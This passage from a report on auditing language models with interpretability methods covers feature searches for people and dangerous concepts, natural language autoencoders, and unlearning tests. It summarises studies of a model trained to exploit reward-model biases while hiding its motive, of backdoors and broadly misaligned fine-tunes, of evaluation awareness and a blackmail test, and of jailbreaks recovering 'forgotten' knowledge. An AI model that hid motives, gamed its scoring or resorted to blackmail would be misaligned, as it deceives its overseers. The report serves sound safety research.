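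Even a deletion that passes these tests may not last. Staufer notes that people can often recover erased information by jailbreaking the model or training it a little further. An auditor could therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on half of the person's facts, then ask about the other half. If the copy recalls facts that were not in the new training text and would be hard to guess, the deletion was incomplete. If it doesn't, the facts may still be recoverable in some other way. The only sure way to remove them is to retrain the model without the data, which is rarely affordable. Staufer and Morehouse's 2026 review of the field still lists the evaluation of "true forgetting" as an unsolved problem.

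### What a search result means

If the search finds a feature, this is good evidence that the model distinguishes the name, provided that an invented name doesn't produce an equally good feature and that suppressing the feature harms recall about this person more than about others. The feature doesn't show which facts the model holds or whether they are true. If several people share the name, the auditor also has to check which of them the feature responds to.

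**The feature also fires for associates.** CLIP's Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence, and one Qwen neuron is used for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. Such a feature shows that the model links the two, but its firing doesn't show which one a passage is about. The problem is worse if the person is rarely mentioned, because most of the firings will then be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppressing the feature to make the model forget one person could also impair its recall of facts about the other. The auditor should therefore also test recall about relatives, colleagues and people with the same surname.

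**If the search finds no feature for the person,** how much that tells the auditor depends on how likely the search was to find one if the model does hold information about them. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% chance that the model holds such information, and the search never finds a feature for someone the model has no information about. If the search finds a feature for 95% of the people the model does hold information about, a failed search lowers the chance to about 5%. If it finds one for half of them, the chance falls to 33%. If it finds one for only 1%, which may be too high for someone with 2,000 mentions, the chance stays just under 50%.

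A model can also repeat private text about someone without having any feature for them. Staufer notes that models are more likely to memorise rare sequences word for word, especially when they appear with little context. A phone number from an obscure web page could be one such sequence.

### How the methods fail, and for whom

Questions, probes and feature searches go wrong for different reasons. A model can answer a question correctly by guessing, or fail to answer because its developer trained it to refuse or because the question was badly worded. A probe for a person's name nearly always succeeds, because the name is a distinctive string of tokens that even an untrained network passes on. A probe for a fact, such as nationality, can succeed by picking up hints in the name. Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and say that stronger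 claims require an intervention. Feature searches mostly go wrong by missing people the model does hold information about.

These differences are useful when the person is famous, because if all three methods agree, they are unlikely to share the same mistake. For a private individual, a feature search adds almost nothing, so the auditor has to rely on asking the model about facts that are hard to guess, wording each question in many ways, and comparing the answers with those it gives about invented people from a similar background.

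Private individuals are also the most likely to ask for erasure. According to figures Staufer cites, they make 84% of the requests to Google to remove links from its search results.

Among people with some public record, a search for a dedicated latent would probably miss those outside the English-speaking world most often. Li and Shi found that models recognised computer scientists at American universities 64% of the time, compared with 33% for those in China and 26% for those in India. Computer scientists with names typical of men scored 0.085 higher than those with names typical of women. These figures measure recall rather than features, but if having less text about a person lowers recall, it should also lower the chance that the model has a latent for them.

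Common names also make auditing harder. A thousand people called Maria Garcia could together appear often enough for the name to have a feature, even if none of them would have one alone. An auditor acting for one of them would find a feature with the right label, but it would reveal almost nothing about her.

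## Can an auditor find dangerous concepts by looking for their features?

An auditor can find features for many broad dangerous concepts, such as deception or security flaws in code, but will probably miss much of the rare, specific knowledge that could do the most harm. If the auditor can name a danger and collect examples of it, a trained classifier usually detects it better than a latent or a neuron. Searching for features is more useful when nobody knows what the danger is.

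### How dangerous concepts differ from people

An auditor can search text for a person's name, but deception has no equivalent word. A forged invoice and a false alibi may have no words in common, so the auditor can't estimate how often deception occurs by counting a word, or check a latent against a list of tokens as Bricken and colleagues did with Arabic script. For latents that don't match a fixed set of tokens, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each latent's description fitted the text on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). If the rater is reliable, these ratings measure selectivity but not sensitivity.

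Dangerous knowledge also tends to be in specific details. Suppose text about dangerous pathogens makes up one token in a million and covers 100 techniques equally. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold for getting a latent is about one token in 12 million. The general topic would probably have a latent, but a single technique, at one token in 100 million, probably would not. The general latent might fire on news about an epidemic as well as on laboratory instructions, so it would reveal little about which techniques the model knows. An SAE's loss also doesn't depend on how dangerous a concept is, so danger alone doesn't make a technique more likely to get a latent.

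An auditor may also find no latent for a dangerous concept because developers filtered text about it out of the training data. If they filtered the model's data, the model may never have learned the concept, but if they filtered only the SAE's data, the model may still have learned it.

Some dangers are behaviours of the model itself, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, it may never occur in the text an auditor uses to train or test a dictionary.

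### Sonnet's latents for lying and other dangers

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Sonnet for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, slurs and subtler kinds of bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, and criminal or dangerous content such as making biological weapons. Some respond both to examples of a concept and to discussions of it, such as insecure code and an essay about insecure code. Changing the activations of latents like these changed what Sonnet wrote.

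Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model has to represent deception somehow to follow the plot of *Othello* or help a bank spot fraud. Finding a latent for lying is therefore almost no evidence that a model is dishonest.

A better test would check whether the latent becomes active when the model makes a claim despite having good evidence that it is false, and stays inactive when the model makes an honest mistake. Even then, the model might only be representing the possibility that the user is lying. Suppressing the latent and checking whether the false statement disappears would help distinguish these explanations.

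### When the auditor knows what to look for

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025 in which SAEs did badly at detecting known concepts. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using either the activations of Gemma 2 9B or an SAE's latents for the same model. The latents gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, badly labelled or mostly of one class. An SAE's ready-made features might have been expected to help in those conditions, which auditors often face when looking for a rare danger.

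The second comparison covered 500 concepts in synthetic text. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a probe and a prompt asking a language model whether the concept was present. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to these findings.

Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the poor results to the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some of the information in the model's activations. A classifier that reads the activations directly therefore has more information to use. They also note that newer studies report better results for SAEs on known concepts, particularly when cost matters.

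*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how well individual neurons in open-weight models detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on what activated them and what they contributed to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore a sensible choice for an auditor who can describe a danger but has no labelled examples of it, and they need no extra training.

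Any of these detectors can miss a concept if the auditor averages its readings over a whole passage. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), Goldberg, Stein and colleagues measured how strongly directions for labelled concepts responded to each token, which in an image is a small patch. In one set of photographs, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored higher than 98% of unrelated tokens, even at the best layer. But most photographs containing a concept had at least one token above that level.

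Using only the strongest activations improved detection. For one Llama model, the F₁ score on a collection of everyday photographs was 0.83, up from 0.69 with the next-best method. For emotions in text, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.45. The emotion result is probably a better guide to how well such detectors would find deception, because deception, like emotion, has no fixed appearance or wording.

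Relying on the strongest token also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If 2% of unrelated tokens exceed a threshold, a harmless 500-token passage will contain about ten of them, so a threshold that works for single tokens is far too low for scanning documents.

### Dangers that nobody has named

Researchers can't train a probe to detect a danger that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to this task because they produce a list of concepts instead of needing one as input. Researchers can then rank those concepts by how well they predict an outcome, such as a biased answer.

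*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* shows how an auditor can find dangerous concepts by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers trained SAEs on two small chat models, then fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice, which made them misbehave more generally. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, averaged the difference between their activations, and checked which SAE latents matched it. The post reports finding latents for villainous characters and for gaslighting, and the researchers didn't have to guess in advance that bad medical advice would strengthen a villain feature.

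Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison without a dictionary, matching each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried it on models with backdoors, models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its method detected when three models encountered topics they had been trained to forget, with success rates from 36% to 95% and few false alarms.

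All three methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They can't reveal a danger that was already present in the earlier version, and an outside auditor who has only the final model can't use them.

SAEs trained for rare concepts or narrow domains are most useful once the auditor has a suspicion to follow up. For example, Anthropic's researchers had already chosen biological weapons as their subject when they added text about them to an SAE's training data.

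### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduce a method that needs no separate unit for each concept. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One receives a list of activations *h* from a single token and writes a short explanation *z* in ordinary language. The other sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations as *ĥ*(*z*). Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

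‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

This loss does not require the explanation to be readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and penalised changes that would have made the explanations drift into gibberish. After training on the summaries, the NLAs accounted for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

A dictionary can identify "modifying a pathogen" only if it has a suitable latent or combination of latents, whereas an NLA can write the phrase. Rare concepts still contribute little to the NLA's average loss, but the model that writes the explanations starts with everything the original model has learned, so it may be able to describe a concept that never appears in the NLA's training text.

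An audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 supports this. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding its motive. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it believed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent auditing the model succeeded only if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in the scoring.

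The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the hidden motive without seeing any of the misaligned model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the habits. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model. This is some of the clearest evidence that a dictionary can miss a dangerous concept in a model because of the dictionary's training data.

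However, NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about the idea behind them. The NLA also didn't help agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, because they found the invented documents almost immediately. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, either. These results come from one model with one planted motive, so the success rate may not carry over to dangers that arise by accident.

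The researchers also used an NLA to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They read the NLA's explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation showed this suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model voiced the suspicion in more transcripts than this method flagged, because the random tokens mostly missed the part where the model said it.

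NLAs also produce false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable. Repeated references to poisons would therefore be better evidence than a single mention of a particular toxin.

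Even an accurate explanation can be misread. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Templeton and colleagues drew the same distinction between knowing about lies and lying.

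The computation required limits how much an auditor can read this way. The main stage of training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, which makes it impractical to explain every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

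### Has the model forgotten dangerous knowledge?

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget hazardous knowledge, a process researchers call unlearning. One common test of cybersecurity knowledge is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that scores near 25% does no better than guessing and appears to have forgotten the subject.

Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through this kind of training and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This measure didn't depend on the model choosing a lettered option. The other nine models may have lost more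 of the knowledge, but the result doesn't show that they lost all of it.

Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion about forgotten facts in general. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models that passed standard tests of forgetting gave different results when the researchers changed the questions. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), though the typical rate may be much lower.

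SAEs might also help control access to dangerous knowledge. Early results were discouraging, but *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reported more success with clamping, which holds selected latents at fixed values. Like reversing a neuron, clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an auditor should describe it as a safeguard rather than deletion. It also depends on the dictionary having latents for the dangerous knowledge.

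Leaving the dangerous text out of training seems to work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against fine-tuning meant to restore the unwanted abilities. Filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing those abilities in models with 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with training compute.

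The same paper raises the concern that a filtered model may be harder to control, because a model might need information about a danger to detect and refuse requests for it. A feature for biological weapons may therefore help make a model safe. An auditor who counted every such feature as a fault would penalise models for being able to detect dangerous requests.

### What to report when a search finds nothing

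An auditor's report should say exactly what the search failed to find, for example that a particular dictionary has no latent specific to nerve agents, or that a probe at one layer could not separate one set of examples. Neither finding justifies saying that the model has no concept of nerve agents. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and failing to find a latent doesn't rule out even the weakest, that the information is present.

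The auditor should also measure how often the same search succeeds. One way is to run it on harmless topics that are about as rare and abstract as the dangerous one, and that the model can answer detailed questions about. Suppose the search finds features for 12 of 60 such topics, or 20%. If the auditor started with a 50% estimate that the model has the dangerous knowledge, finding nothing would lower it to only about 44%, by the same reasoning as in a search for a person.

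Auditors need similar care when interpreting a detector that raises no alarms on a model's traffic. If it raises none in 3 million tokens, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would raise fewer than one alarm per million tokens of similar text, assuming that alarms occur independently. If the detector catches only 20% of real cases, there could still be up to five real cases per million tokens. These limits don't apply to a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the traffic.

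For a model with no known access to filtered or unfiltered training data, a careful statement might read:

> We searched one dictionary, trained on general text at the model's middle layer, for latents specific to modifying pathogens, and found none. The same search found latents for only 12 of 60 similarly rare, harmless topics that the model knows about, so finding none here is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Specialists questioned the model in three languages and got no detailed answers. We did not test whether further training would change this, and we draw no conclusion about whether the knowledge remains in the weights.
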